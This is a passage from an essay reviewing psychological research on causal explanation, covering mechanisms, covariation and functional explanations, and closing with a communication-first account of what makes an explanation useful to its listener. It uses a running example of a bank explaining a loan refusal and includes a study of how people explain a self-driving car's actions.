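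That inference is a mistake according to the original diagram. However, people seem to have filled in a missing step, in which smoking harms cells and the harmed cells affect both the lungs and the blood vessels. Bad blood vessels are then evidence of harmed cells, which makes the inference reasonable. So an explainer who gives only the bare pattern cannot be sure which pattern the explainee will reason from.

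### Causal patterns and new categories

To test whether people use these patterns, psychologists have taught them new categories. Waldmann and colleagues gave 40 students cards that each described a person's weight, pallor and perspiration. Each feature came in a strong or a mild form, such as "sweating on face" or "perspiring on forehead". The students answered yes or no to each card and immediately learned whether they were right.

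All the participants saw the same descriptions. Half had read that the features were symptoms of a new disease, caused by a virus that was stronger in some patients than in others, which is a common-cause pattern. The other half had read that the features might trigger a new emotional response in people who saw them, which is a common-effect pattern.

Some students in each half had to learn an adding category, where the answer was yes if at least two of the three features were strong. The others had to learn a matching category, where the answer was yes if weight and perspiration were both strong or both mild, regardless of pallor. A virus that varies in strength should produce matching symptoms, because a strong virus makes them all strong and a weak one leaves them all mild. The emotional-response story gives no reason to expect a match. If the causes add up, a person with three mild features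 should be the least likely to trigger a response, yet in the matching category the answer for that person was yes.

The average number of errors per student was:

| Story | Adding category | Matching category |
|---|---|---|
| Virus (common cause) | 30.9 | 29.3 |
| Emotional response (common effect) | 17.4 | 44.3 |

Fair comparisons between forms of explanation are rare, but this one is close, because the facts on the cards were identical and only the causal story changed. Students who read the emotional-response story made two and a half times as many errors on the matching category as on the adding one. In the matching category, they made an average of 8.2 errors about the person with three mild features, compared with 2.6 among students who had read about the virus.

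Students given the virus story found the two categories about equally hard. Waldmann and colleagues had expected this, because students could also suppose that the virus was strong in people with the disease and weak in everyone else, which fits the adding category. That is plausible, but it means their theory could also have explained several other results. Each of the four groups had only ten students, though the paper's other experiments found similar effects of causal stories with different subject matter.

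Neither pattern was better in general, since both the fewest errors and the most occurred with the common-effect story. A causal pattern seems to help when it matches how the facts are arranged, and a badly chosen one can make the same facts hard to learn. Every group was given a story, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the wrong pattern is worse than none.

In four experiments, Woo-kyoung Ahn asked people to sort items into categories of their own making. The items had features that formed a causal chain, shared a cause or shared an effect. People were more likely to rely on their causal knowledge when the features shared a cause or an effect than when they formed a chain, and Ahn concluded that the first two patterns are more natural structures for concepts. Perhaps this is because a shared cause or effect gives a category a centre, while a chain has only a beginning and an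 end. But a pattern that is a poor basis for sorting things into kinds can still be a good way to explain an event. Much of a story's plot is a causal chain, and Wilson and Keil observed that people remember long stories with complicated causal plots.

Rehder, in *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, gave 108 students a short description of an invented category, such as "Lake Victoria Shrimp". The shrimp had four typical features, including a large amount of a certain neurotransmitter, a long-lasting flight response and an accelerated sleep cycle. One group learned that the first feature caused the other three, and another group learned that the first three caused the fourth. A control group learned only the features. Everyone then rated shrimp with every possible combination of features, from 0 to 100, on how well they belonged to the category.

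The causal groups' ratings varied much more than the control group's, which ranged only from 66 to 76. In the common-effect group, a shrimp with none of the typical features received an average rating of 70, while one with only the effect received 26. Adding this typical feature made the shrimp a worse example, presumably because none of the feature's causes was present. Adding one cause raised the rating to about 57, a second raised it to 74 and a third to 91, so the first cause made by far the largest difference.

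Rehder's model accounts for this with a little probability. Each cause that is present produces the effect with probability m, and unknown background causes produce it with probability b. If n causes are present, the chance of the effect is therefore:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ(1 − b)

For the common-effect group, the best-fitting values averaged 0.325 for m and 0.28 for b. With these values, the chance of the effect is 0.28 with no cause, 0.51 with one, 0.67 with two and 0.78 with three, so each further cause adds less than the one before. The model has four adjustable numbers for each student's sixteen ratings, so a good overall fit is not very surprising. The model also captures the difference between the patterns, which is more impressive. Students who had learned the common-cause pattern expected the three effects to go together, but those who had learned the common-effect pattern had no such expectation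 about the three causes.

The students never saw any members of the category, so they must have drawn these expectations from what Rehder told them. This is good evidence that people can apply a causal pattern to cases they have not seen. But Rehder also gave them a sentence or two about how each cause worked, so they knew more than which features caused which. And because he invented the shrimp, the ratings can be checked against his model but not against any real animal.

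### Recognising a pattern in another subject

People are bad at discovering causal patterns for themselves. Johnson and Ahn describe an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which people observed three variables and had to decide whether one caused the other two or two caused the third. After 160 trials they were right less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and nearly half did no better than chance. In another task, people could intervene on the variables and had to pick the right arrangement from 18. They succeeded 33 per cent of the time, well above the 5.6 per cent expected from guessing but still poor. Stating the pattern in an explanation can save people a lot of fruitless work.

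Ideally they would then recognise the pattern elsewhere. Population growth and the melting of the polar ice caps are both cases of positive feedback, in which a change strengthens its own cause. A larger population has more children, and less ice reflects less sunlight, so more ice melts. Someone who sees the similarity could use what she knows about one to think about the other.

Beginners mostly don't notice causal structure. Rottman, Gentner and Goldwater (2012), in *Causal Systems Categories*, asked college students to sort descriptions of real phenomena, which could be grouped by topic, such as economics or biology, or by causal structure, such as negative feedback or a causal chain. Novices in the physical sciences sorted mainly by topic, and experts by causal structure. Rottman and colleagues take this to suggest that training in science helps people see causal structures. It may,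 but people who notice such structures easily may also be more likely to stay in science, and comparing novices with experts can't separate the two explanations.

In *Analogy and Explanation in Learning Causal System Categories*, Goldwater and Gentner describe a study in which novices worked through a small set of real phenomena before doing the sorting task. The training used causal explanations and comparisons between pairs of cases. In a fuller account, *On the acquisition of abstract knowledge* (2015), Goldwater and Gentner conclude that this kind of learning fosters the ability to detect a causal pattern in several contexts. They emphasise spelling out the causal structure of a case and matching each part of one case to a part of another.

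*Building Abstraction* supports this with a later experiment, in which people prompted to compare cases were better than a baseline group at recognising the key causal principle in new examples. People who had represented the first causal system correctly were also more likely to notice the principle later, and those who matched the parts of the cases more accurately had a further advantage. So comparing cases seems to do more than make up for a poor understanding of the first one.

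If the bank describes only how Mara's lost work led it to refuse her, she may think of this as a fact about banks. She might learn more if she also heard how a small shop lost its supplier after a slow month, paid late, and so got worse terms from the next supplier.

The causal view also comes close to the case for rules here. Someone who learns that a change tends to keep growing when it strengthens its own cause has learned a generalisation. She reached it by thinking about causes, but she can apply it to new cases much as Mara applies the bank's rule to her sister.

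### Mechanism against covariation

A causal pattern leaves out how each cause produces its effect, and the mechanism supplies this. What counts as a mechanism depends on what we want to explain. Suppose Mary talks on her phone while driving and hits a truck. The mechanism is that she is distracted and doesn't see the red light. But if we want to explain how Mary held up traffic on the motorway, the crash is part of the mechanism.

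A mechanism can explain how something came about or how it works. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes asking how a person acquired a mental capacity from asking how the capacity works, for example how people encode memories of events. We answer the first question by describing earlier causes and the second by describing parts and what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, philosophers have often focused on parts and wholes, but it is also common to think of a mechanism as a set of factors that lead to an effect. The story of Mara's bad spring describes earlier causes. To explain how its system works, the bank would have to describe how the system turns her application into an estimate of risk.

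The alternative to a mechanism is covariation, meaning that the effect occurs more often with the cause than without it. A simple measure is the difference between the two rates:

ΔP = P(effect given cause) − P(effect given no cause)

In Vienna, ΔP for the First Clinic was a little over 0.06 (10 per cent minus less than 4 per cent). In principle this is enough to make a causal link likely, but people also want to know the mechanism. In 1995, Ahn and colleagues told people that John had had an accident on Route 7 and let them ask questions to find out why. They mostly asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether John was drunk, and seldom asked whether other people had also had accidents that night.

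Medical researchers once reported that covering warts with duct tape removed 85 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent for freezing. Johnson and Ahn suggest that many people would doubt this until they heard the proposed mechanism, in which the tape irritates the skin and the irritation triggers the immune system to attack the virus that causes the wart. Other experiments support their suggestion. People find the same statistical evidence more persuasive when they can think of a plausible mechanism linking cause and effect, as with cut brake lines and a car crash, than when they can't, as with a flat tyre and a car that won't start.

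An experiment by Ahn and colleagues shows that a mechanism contributes something besides a correlation. Mechanisms do convey correlations. When we hear that tape irritates skin and that irritation rouses the immune system, we learn about two more, which may simply add to the first. To test whether this explains the effect of mechanisms, the researchers asked one group of people to judge how strong a correlation was implied by statements such as "John does not know how to drive". They then compared these statements with purely statistical ones of equal strength, for example that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. A second group was much readier to attribute the accident to the cause when they had the mechanism.

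In the experiments by Vasil and Lombrozo, people read about relationships that nobody would expect, such as one between raising twins and noticing an approaching tsunami early. A table showed how often the two went together among 160 residents of a coastal town. Some people also read a possible mechanism, in which parents of twins get used to spotting fine differences and so notice subtle changes in their surroundings. Then they rated, on a nine-point scale, how strong the causal relationship was, how good it was as an explanation, or how well they felt they understood it. In the second experiment, with 251 people, the ratings rose by these amounts:

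| What people rated | Rise from almost no covariation to perfect covariation | Rise from no mechanism to full mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Causal strength | 4.87 | 0.44 |
| Quality of the explanation | 2.98 | 1.04 |
| Sense of understanding | 2.12 | 0.91 |

Covariation affected causal ratings more than it affected the other two ratings, while the mechanism raised explanation ratings the most. The difference in the effect of mechanism was not significant in the first experiment, perhaps because people had just practised reading data tables, but it appeared in all three later experiments that compared a full mechanism with none. For instance, when the mechanism was part of the statement, it raised explanation ratings by 2.07 points and causal ratings by 1.37.

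In the table, covariation raised the ratings of explanations by almost three times as much as the mechanism did, but the comparison favors covariation. The data went from almost no relationship to a perfect one, whereas the mechanism was rather far-fetched and people knew it only as the researchers' idea. A mechanism that scientists had confirmed might have raised the ratings more.

The last experiment, with 405 people, tested how people would use explanations, not only how they rated them. It asked whether Tara or Susan was more likely to notice a tsunami early. In one version, Tara is raising twins and Susan has had little to do with twins. In a broader version, Tara is an expert at detecting forged paintings and Susan is a motivational speaker. People who had earlier seen strong covariation favoured Tara by 0.54 points more on a seven-point scale in the first version, but it made no difference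 in the broader one. The mechanism raised confidence in Tara by 0.30 points in the first version and 0.88 in the broader one.

This fits the Explanation for Export hypothesis better than Lombrozo and Carey's earlier data did, because it concerns new cases and not just which answers people accept. Mara would have the same advantage if she knew why the bank trusts its old customers. However, Vasil and Lombrozo chose broader cases where they expected people to see that the mechanism might apply. It is equally important to test cases that look suitable but where the mechanism fails, such as an art expert who has lost her sight. People who had learned the mechanism might do well on those cases, or they might over-apply it as readily as others over-apply a rule.

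A plausible mechanism can make people worse at judging probabilities. Ahn and Bailenson asked people to explain why Kim had a traffic accident. People thought it more likely that she had it because she was short-sighted and there was a severe storm than because of either alone. This is an error, because two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. Johnson and Ahn attribute the error to how easily people can imagine Kim's poor eyesight and the bad visibility combining to cause a crash. People did not make the error when the explanations were given as bare statistics, such as that accidents were more common that night.

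The mechanism people have in mind also affects how they treat later evidence. Both scientists and laypeople give less weight to data that conflict with a causal theory they already hold than to data that agree with it. This is often sensible, since one odd result shouldn't overturn a well-supported theory, but it may also make a convincing but wrong mechanism hard to dislodge.

### What people retain of a mechanism

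People also remember much less of a mechanism than they think, like Keil's students with their derailleurs. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002, people's ratings of how well they understood a device fell sharply once they had tried to explain it. People were much more accurate in judging their knowledge of facts (such as the capital of England), procedures (such as baking biscuits) and film plots. So the illusion of explanatory depth is more than ordinary overconfidence, and complex causal systems seem particularly likely to produce it. Even experienced cyclists cannot reliably draw the mechanism of a bicycle, according to *Causal reasoning without mechanism*.

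Johnson and Ahn conclude that people usually store a few bare details and a placeholder, which is a belief that some mechanism exists even though they couldn't describe it. The bare details may be enough for everyday matters. We know that people drink water after exercise because they are thirsty, and most of us don't need to know the physiology. For toilets and tides, people store less detail, so the placeholder makes up more of their knowledge.

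Vasil and Lombrozo's experiments provide some evidence on whether it is worth explaining the full mechanism if most people end up with only a placeholder. They gave some people only a pointer, a vague statement that raising twins may affect how people process patterns and so may eventually help them detect a tsunami. In one experiment, the pointer had no significant effect on any rating. In the next, it raised ratings of explanations by 0.66 points, not significantly less than the full mechanism's 1.04. In the third, it raised them by only 0.50 points, compared with 2.07 for the full mechanism.

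So vaguely pointing to a mechanism may make an explanation seem somewhat better, though less reliably than describing a real one. This is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because the pointer gives people very little they could use. Mara would learn almost nothing if the bank told her that "a multi-step process" connects her debts to its decision, but she might still find the explanation a little more satisfying. The experiment on new cases didn't include a pointer, so it is unclear whether one helps people do anything more.

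Psychologists also disagree about how people store the details they do keep. Some think causal knowledge forms a network that links each cause to its effects, and people can follow the links as far as they like. Others think it consists of schemas, which are separate clusters of knowledge about familiar situations. In their view, we have a schema in which sex causes pregnancy and another in which pregnancy causes nausea, but perhaps none that connects sex with nausea.

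In a network, we can define a mechanism by probabilities alone. Y is the mechanism by which X affects Z if Z is more likely with X than without it, but X makes no further difference once we know about Y:

P(Z | X) > P(Z | not X), but P(Z | X, Y) = P(Z | not X, Y)

For example, field mice were scarcer in some British villages when more villagers had never married, because unmarried villagers kept more cats. The village elders mistakenly believed that marriage caused mice. Among villages with the same number of cats (Y here), marriage would make no difference to the number of mice.

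Johnson and Ahn tested the two views in 2015 with chains of three events. In one, Carl studied, learned the material and got a perfect score. In another, Brad drank a glass of wine, fell asleep and had a dream. People agreed that each event in both chains caused the next. They also agreed that studying caused Carl's perfect score, but they denied that the wine made Brad dream. The links in the two kinds of chain were equally strong, so weak links can't explain the difference. The result favours schemas, because someone with a complete network should have been able to follow both chains to the end.

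People can combine causal links when the material is new to them. In an experiment by Baetu and Baker, people who learned how A was related to B and how B was related to C correctly inferred how A was related to C. Johnson and Ahn suggest that people rely on statistics or rules in such cases because they have no familiar stories to consult. With familiar events, people look for a story that leads from the first event to the last, and if none comes to mind, they reject the connection between the two.

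This matters for causal explanations because most of them concern familiar things. Mara may agree that losing work made her live on credit, that living on credit put her in debt, and that her debts led to the loan refusal, but still not accept that losing work led to the refusal. An explainer who wants her to draw that conclusion should probably state it rather than expect her to infer it from the separate links.

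### Diagrams and text

An explainer can describe a mechanism in words or draw it, and research on how people reason about machines gives some reason to draw it. People who think aloud while solving problems about pulleys or gears tend to gesture before they put an idea into words. Spatial ability, but not verbal ability, predicts how well they do. Holding a visual pattern in memory interferes with the task, while holding words in memory doesn't. Mechanical reasoning therefore seems to use the same mental resources as looking at a picture.

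Mary Hegarty showed people diagrams of pulley systems and asked, for example, which way one pulley would turn if someone pulled the rope. They took longer when there were more parts between the rope and the pulley, so they apparently worked through the system one part at a time rather than picturing the whole machine moving at once. A clear description in the right order might suit this kind of reasoning well, because sentences also present a mechanism one part at a time.

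None of these experiments gave some people a diagram and others a written description of the same machine, so they don't show which would teach more. The answer may well depend on the causal pattern. Mara can follow her chain in a single sentence, so arrows would add little. In causal homeostasis, the effects lead back to their causes, so someone reading a written description has to remember where it started until it returns to that point. A diagram would be more useful there, at least if the explainee knows how to read the arrows.

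Drawing the connections also might not ensure that people combine them. Lance Rips and Dedre Gentner told people about a closed room with a pan of water in it and asked how quantities such as air temperature, evaporation and air pressure affected one another. People very often said that one quantity changed a second and the second changed a third, but that the first had no effect on the third. They had no diagram, and one with all the arrows in place might have made the contradiction obvious. But Brad's wine and his dream were only two short steps apart, and people who had accepted both steps still denied the connection.

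## The case for fitting the explanation to the question

The same question can be a request for different explanations, and a perfect answer to one request could be useless as an answer to another. Suppose Mara asks the bank, "Why did you refuse me?" If she wants to know how the system reached its decision, the bank should describe the steps between her application and its estimate of her risk. If she wants to know what the bank gains by turning away people like her, it should talk about losses from unpaid loans. If her neighbour got a loan despite debts as heavy as hers, she may want to know what made the difference.

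On this view, a good explanation supplies whatever the person receiving it lacks. People lack different things, so it is a mistake to ask whether rules or mechanisms make the best explanations. Supporters can accept most of the evidence for both rival views. They agree that Mara needs a rule to predict what will happen to her sister and that Semmelweis needed a mechanism to make the First Clinic safer, and deny only that one form would have served them both.

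### What people hear in "why?"

A "why" question can ask how something came about or what it is for, but people seldom notice the ambiguity. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, showed 100 American adults questions such as "Why does the mononykus have such a long tail?" (the mononykus was a small dinosaur) and asked whether the speaker really wanted to know how the tail became long or what its purpose was. People chose the purpose 86 per cent of the time for animals and 95 per cent for manufactured objects, such as a baking tool full of holes. For non-living natural things, such as pointy rocks, they chose the "how" question 87 per cent of the time.

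Another 100 people, who saw no "why" question, picked which of the two questions they would rather have answered. Their choices followed the same pattern: most preferred to learn the purpose of animals' features (75 per cent) and of objects' features (92 per cent), but how the features of rocks and other non-living things came about (80 per cent). So people may like an explanation because it answers the question they already had in mind, not because they think its form explains better in general.

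If so, an explainer can easily answer the wrong question. Mara might ask why the bank's form has a box for her previous address. A programmer could truthfully reply that the system reads the box and looks up her credit history, but Mara wanted to know what the bank needs the history for.

### Three stances towards one car

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a strategy for interpreting something's behaviour a stance. Keil's "modes of construal" are a similar idea in psychology. Take a self-driving car that stops at a crossing where two people are waiting. We can explain this from any of three stances:

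- From the physical or mechanical stance, we think about parts and physical laws. The car's computer sent a signal that raised the pressure in the brake lines, and the brake pads gripped the discs. Someone who knows this can work out that the car will need more room to stop on ice, or what a leak in a brake line would do.
- From the design stance, we think about what the engineers built the car to do. It has a system for stopping before it hits anybody. Someone who knows this can predict that the car will also stop for a cyclist, even if she knows nothing about brakes. But she has to assume that the system is working properly.
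- From the intentional stance, we treat the car as an agent with beliefs and goals. It noticed the pedestrians and wanted to let them cross before driving on to the station. Someone who thinks this way can predict that the car will set off again when they have crossed, and that it will find another route if the road is closed. She will go wrong if the car has goals or blind spots that no human driver would have.

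Predictions based on goals hold up well when circumstances change. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, illustrate this with a comparison by the psychologist William James. Romeo moves toward Juliet as iron filings move toward a magnet. If someone builds a wall between them, the filings stay pressed against it, but Romeo climbs over. Because we know his goal, we can be fairly sure he will reach Juliet even if we can't predict his route.

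However, people who think about purposes pay less attention to mechanisms. In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) studied cases such as one in which a gunman fires at a man, a bodyguard rushes to block the bullet, and a bystander accidentally trips the bodyguard. The victim would have lived without the bystander, but nothing physical passed between them. Lombrozo found that when people saw events as serving a purpose, their judgments of what caused an outcome depended less on such physical connections.

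People who know what something is for may even think they know how it works. Adam Alter and colleagues found that the illusion of explanatory depth was larger when they encouraged people to think abstractly, which tends to involve thinking about functions. A passenger who knows that the car stops to protect pedestrians may therefore think she knows how it detects them.

Purpose explanations can also seem right when they are false. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo) reports five studies in which 852 people judged such explanations partly by how well a thing's form suited its supposed function. This often works. Wings, for example, are good for flying and evolved for flying. But noses are good for holding up glasses, and worms' tunnels are good for aerating soil, though neither exists for that reason. An explanation may fit a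 person's question and expectations and still mislead her.

### Whether functional and mechanistic understanding differ in kind

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld ask whether understanding a thing's function and understanding its mechanism are two kinds of understanding, or one kind of understanding of two different things. Their weak differentiation thesis is that the things understood are different. Their strong thesis is that the mind also relates to those things in different ways.

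They support the weak thesis with experiments such as one by Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne. People read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckles come from a gene and attract butterflies that pollinate it. The researchers asked why narps have speckles, and people could mention the gene, the butterflies or both. They then described other plants that either had the same gene or also attracted butterflies for pollination. People who had mentioned the butterflies were more likely than others to expect similar speckles on plants that attracted butterflies, and less likely to expect them on plants with the same gene. But people chose their own explanations, so those who already cared more about functions may have both explained the speckles and generalised to other plants by function.

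Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld think such differences do not establish the strong thesis. Someone who knows statistics can draw conclusions about what is likely, and someone who knows geometry can draw conclusions that are certain, but we don't usually say that they know things in different ways.

They offer two tentative arguments for the strong thesis. The first is that functions provide a standard. If we know that an alarm clock is for waking its owner, we can judge how well it works, which we couldn't do from a description of its circuits alone. The second is that this standard depends on a point of view. A fawn's camouflaging spots are good for the fawn but bad for a mountain lion. So functional understanding seems to include some sense of how things ought to go, as a desire does.

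A sceptic could reply that we can know what the spots do for the fawn without caring whether it escapes, so the standard is just one more fact. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld allow for this, since they require only that we see what is desirable from the fawn's perspective. But that makes it harder to see why the relation between mind and world has changed.

Their other argument is that functional understanding requires fewer facts. We can be satisfied with the explanation that the clock beeps to wake its owner without knowing whether it is electronic or pneumatic, while a mechanistic explanation has to describe what actually happens inside. This seems to be a difference in what people need to know, which the weak thesis already covers.

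The weak thesis is enough for most practical purposes, because it implies that someone can have one sort of understanding without the other. A passenger and a mechanic both need to understand the car, but the mechanic can't repair its brakes by knowing that it stops to protect pedestrians.

### How it works and how it came to be

Even a request for a mechanism is ambiguous, because the person asking may want to know how something works or how it came about. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, tested which of these explanations people prefer.

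In one study, 100 adults watched twelve short animations, such as an owl twisting its head almost all the way round. They mostly preferred to learn how the twisting works rather than how the owl's neck came to exist. Another 100 people compared two explanations of each animation and usually found the one about working parts more informative. For the owl, that explanation was that the bones in its neck have large openings, so its blood vessels can slide through without breaking.

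The animations showed things in motion, which probably made people curious about how the motion works. Someone looking at a still picture of the Grand Canyon might well have been more interested in how it formed. Even so, the distinction between how something works and how it formed may help explain an old disagreement among psychologists, some of whom report that people prefer mechanisms to purposes while others report the opposite. Joo and colleagues point out that studies in which people preferred mechanisms tend to describe working parts, such as the pump and pipes of a refrigerator. Studies in which people preferred purposes often compared them with origins, for example that the mononykus has a long tail because its feathers were big and stuck out.

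The same may be true of their own earlier study, in which the question about the mononykus was how its tail became long. People might have been less keen to learn the tail's purpose if the alternative had been to learn how the tail moves.

### Contrasts and the choice of a cause

A "why" question can also leave out what the speaker is comparing the event with. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not Eve, or why he ate the apple and not a pear. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a question like this always involves a set of alternatives. Contrastive explanations address one of those alternatives directly.

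A cause can explain an event without explaining why it happened in one case and not another. Mara's debts explain why the bank refused her, but not why it refused her and accepted her equally indebted neighbour. The difference is that he has been a customer for ten years. If she asks instead why the bank refused her this spring when it would have accepted her last autumn, the answer is that she lost work in between. To answer a contrastive question, the bank has to name something that differs between the two cases, which rules out most of the true things it could say.

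Every event has more causes than anyone could list, so explainers must choose which to mention even when nobody states a contrast. In an example from the philosopher Norwood Hanson, a man dies in a carriage accident. A doctor attributes the death to bleeding, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. All four can be right, because each cause is part of the same causal history.

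According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, each speaker picks a particular cause because they are presumably talking to someone who can use it. The barrister addresses a jury, and the carriage-builder addresses the people who will design the next model. This explains their choices better than their professions do. If the doctor happened to see the crash and the court asked her whether the driver was paying attention, describing the injuries would be unhelpful.

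### Explaining what a self-driving car did

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared purposes, mechanisms and counterfactuals in the same situations. They made 14 animations of traffic seen from above, each 5 to 15 seconds long, in which a blue car did something that might need explaining. In one, the car turned right at a corner that blocked its view and then stopped for pedestrians.

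In the first study, 54 people each watched seven animations. For each one, they described what the car did, then explained why it took these actions and not others to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. The researchers set the plain descriptions aside and kept 986 explanations. In the second study, 382 other people each rated 13 explanations of one animation, so that every explanation had at least five raters. The researchers averaged the ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was into a single quality score.

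Explanations that people wrote to answer the purpose question scored an estimated 0.09 higher than counterfactuals (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and those that answered the question about influences scored 0.10 higher. These differences are small compared with the variation among answers to the same question. For the car at the corner, one person's answer that it acted to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while another's answer that it just followed directions scored 2.06.

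The type of question was also a poor guide to what people wrote. Raters judged that 719 of the 986 explanations (73 per cent) combined at least two modes. Even among the plain descriptions, 38 per cent contained phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "waited to". The raters' impressions of the explanations may therefore be more informative. The more an explanation seemed to them to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better they thought it was. This impression predicted their judgments of quality better than anything else the researchers measured.

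The comparison put counterfactuals at a disadvantage, though. Under the instructions, people had to describe changes to the scene, and the car's new actions did not need to be the best ones. Raters then judged these descriptions as explanations of why the car behaved as it did, which the writers had not tried to explain. The purpose question was why the car took these actions "over different actions", so it called for a contrast as well as a goal.

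Gyevnar and colleagues also told half the writers that the car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to the ratings, and the researchers conclude that people readily attribute goals to machines. That conclusion is probably right, but the rating questions always called the car self-driving. The study therefore can't show whether raters would judge the same explanation differently if they thought a person was driving.

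If good explanations fit the question, people who want to know different things should prefer different explanations of the same car's behaviour. Gyevnar and colleagues could have tested this, because they asked raters why they might want an explanation before showing them any. The possible answers included finding out what the car would do next and what it would have done in other circumstances. They published the raters' answers but did not use them in their analysis.

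### An explanation's value to the listener

To predict which explanation will suit which person, we need a more exact idea of what it means to supply what someone lacks. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard propose one in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They imagine a listener who knows that something happened, is unsure which of several causal situations he is in, and has a choice to make. "E because C" is true in a situation if C is one of the actual causes of E there. When the listener hears this, he discards the situations in which it is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

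P(situation | message) ∝ P(situation) × (1 if the message is true there, otherwise 0)

He then chooses an action. An explanation is good to the extent that it improves the results:

Goodness = expected payoff with the explanation − expected payoff without it

The payoffs in this formula are those of the situation he is really in, not of the one he believes he is in.

In the main example, a thatched house catches fire during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them causes fires. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: thatch alone, drought alone, both together, or either one on its own. Replacing his roof has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if thatch is not a cause of fires and −1 if it is. In fact, a fire needs both thatch and drought, but Alice has time to mention only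 one.

Before she speaks, Bob's expected payoff from keeping his roof is (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = −0.5. If she mentions the thatch, he rules out the possibility of drought alone, and his expected payoff falls to −1. If she mentions the drought, he rules out the possibility of thatch alone, and it rises to −0.33. Either way he eliminates one of the four possibilities, so he gets the same amount of information.

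The model allows for imperfect choices. If v is what Bob expects from keeping the roof, he replaces it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^βv), where a higher β means that he more reliably picks the better option. With β = 1, the results are:

| What Bob hears | Expected payoff from keeping the roof | Chance he replaces it | Real expected payoff | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.50 | 62% | −0.38 | – |
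| "Because of the thatch" | −1.00 | 73% | −0.27 | +0.11 |
| "Because of the drought", taken literally | −0.33 | 58% | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| "Because of the drought", when Bob asks himself why Alice chose it | +1.00 | 27% | −0.73 | −0.35 |

It is true that the drought was a cause, but Bob would be better off hearing nothing. The last row shows why Harding and her colleagues base their measure on a listener who thinks about the speaker's choice. If Alice always picks the most useful message, she would have mentioned the thatch if it mattered. Bob therefore concludes that only the drought did, and he will probably keep a dangerous roof. (The thatch explanation scores 0.11 whether or not he reasons this way.)

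For the same reason, it can be worth stating a cause the listener already knows. Suppose Bob knows that Charlie is cross with him for being late, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. If Alice says only "because you were late", Bob can infer that he needn't apologise for the birthday. Likewise, if the bank's explanation mentions only Mara's debts, she might conclude that nothing else counted against her, so the bank should not leave out a recent bankruptcy.

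Measuring explanations by their results has an odd consequence, however. If Bob always picked the better option, he would replace his roof without any explanation, since −0.5 is already less than 0. The thatch explanation would then have a goodness of zero, although he would have learned something true and important about fires. Harding and colleagues reply to such worries that the choices in their model can be very abstract and need not be practical decisions the listener is about to make.

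### Whether "it depends" predicts anything

One objection to that reply is that if the best explanation depends on the listener's interests, and those interests can be anything, then we can defend any explanation by imagining a suitable listener. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a similar complaint about van Fraassen's theory, which holds that the context determines which facts are relevant to a question. They argued that he put so few limits on relevance that, with enough ingenuity, someone could use any fact to explain any other.

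The communication-first account requires an explanation to state a cause, which answers this version of the objection. The requirement rules out the man's birth control pills, for example, whatever the listener wants to know.

But the requirement doesn't determine which of the many real causes an explainer should mention. When the explainer doesn't know what the listener needs, Harding and her colleagues suggest imagining him playing a "manipulation game", in which he has to choose one factor to change and scores whenever changing it would change the outcome.

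Suppose 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs and 80 per cent of summers bring a drought, independently of each other. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference in the 80 per cent of cases with a drought, while changing the weather makes a difference only in the 10 per cent with thatch. The explainer should therefore mention the thatch, the rarer cause. If either is enough for a fire, changing the roof makes a difference only in the 20 per cent of cases without a drought, while changing the weather makes a difference in the 90 per cent without thatch. She should then mention the drought, the more common cause.

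In experiments, people tend to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needs both causes, and the normal one when either is enough. The account predicts this definite and rather surprising pattern, but psychologists had found it before Harding and her colleagues explained it. And when each factor is either present or absent, a factor's score in the game is a causal version of ΔP, an older measure of covariation, so part of the account's success is due to existing theories of causal strength. The prediction also stops holding once the explainer learns what the listener needs. If thatch were common and drought rare, the game would favour mentioning the drought, but Bob would still need to hear about his roof.

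A more direct test is to change what people need and see whether they value different explanations. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, review evidence that people find explanations more satisfying when they seem to support useful learning. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, tested this by giving people different tasks. In their first experiment, 412 people read about invented things such as the glenta, a microorganism with light-seeking receptors that make it rise to the sea's surface by day, where it replenishes its oxygen. They rated explanations of why it rises from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Most of them knew that they would then have to predict whether a hidden organism also rises, given its internal causes, its needs or its species. The average ratings were:

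| What people would predict from | Mechanism ("its receptors make it rise") | Purpose ("to replenish oxygen") | Category ("it's a glenta") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 7.44 | 6.57 | 3.64 |
| Needs | 6.64 | 7.49 | 3.52 |
| Species | 7.46 | 7.27 | 4.03 |
| No prediction | 6.76 | 7.22 | 3.04 |

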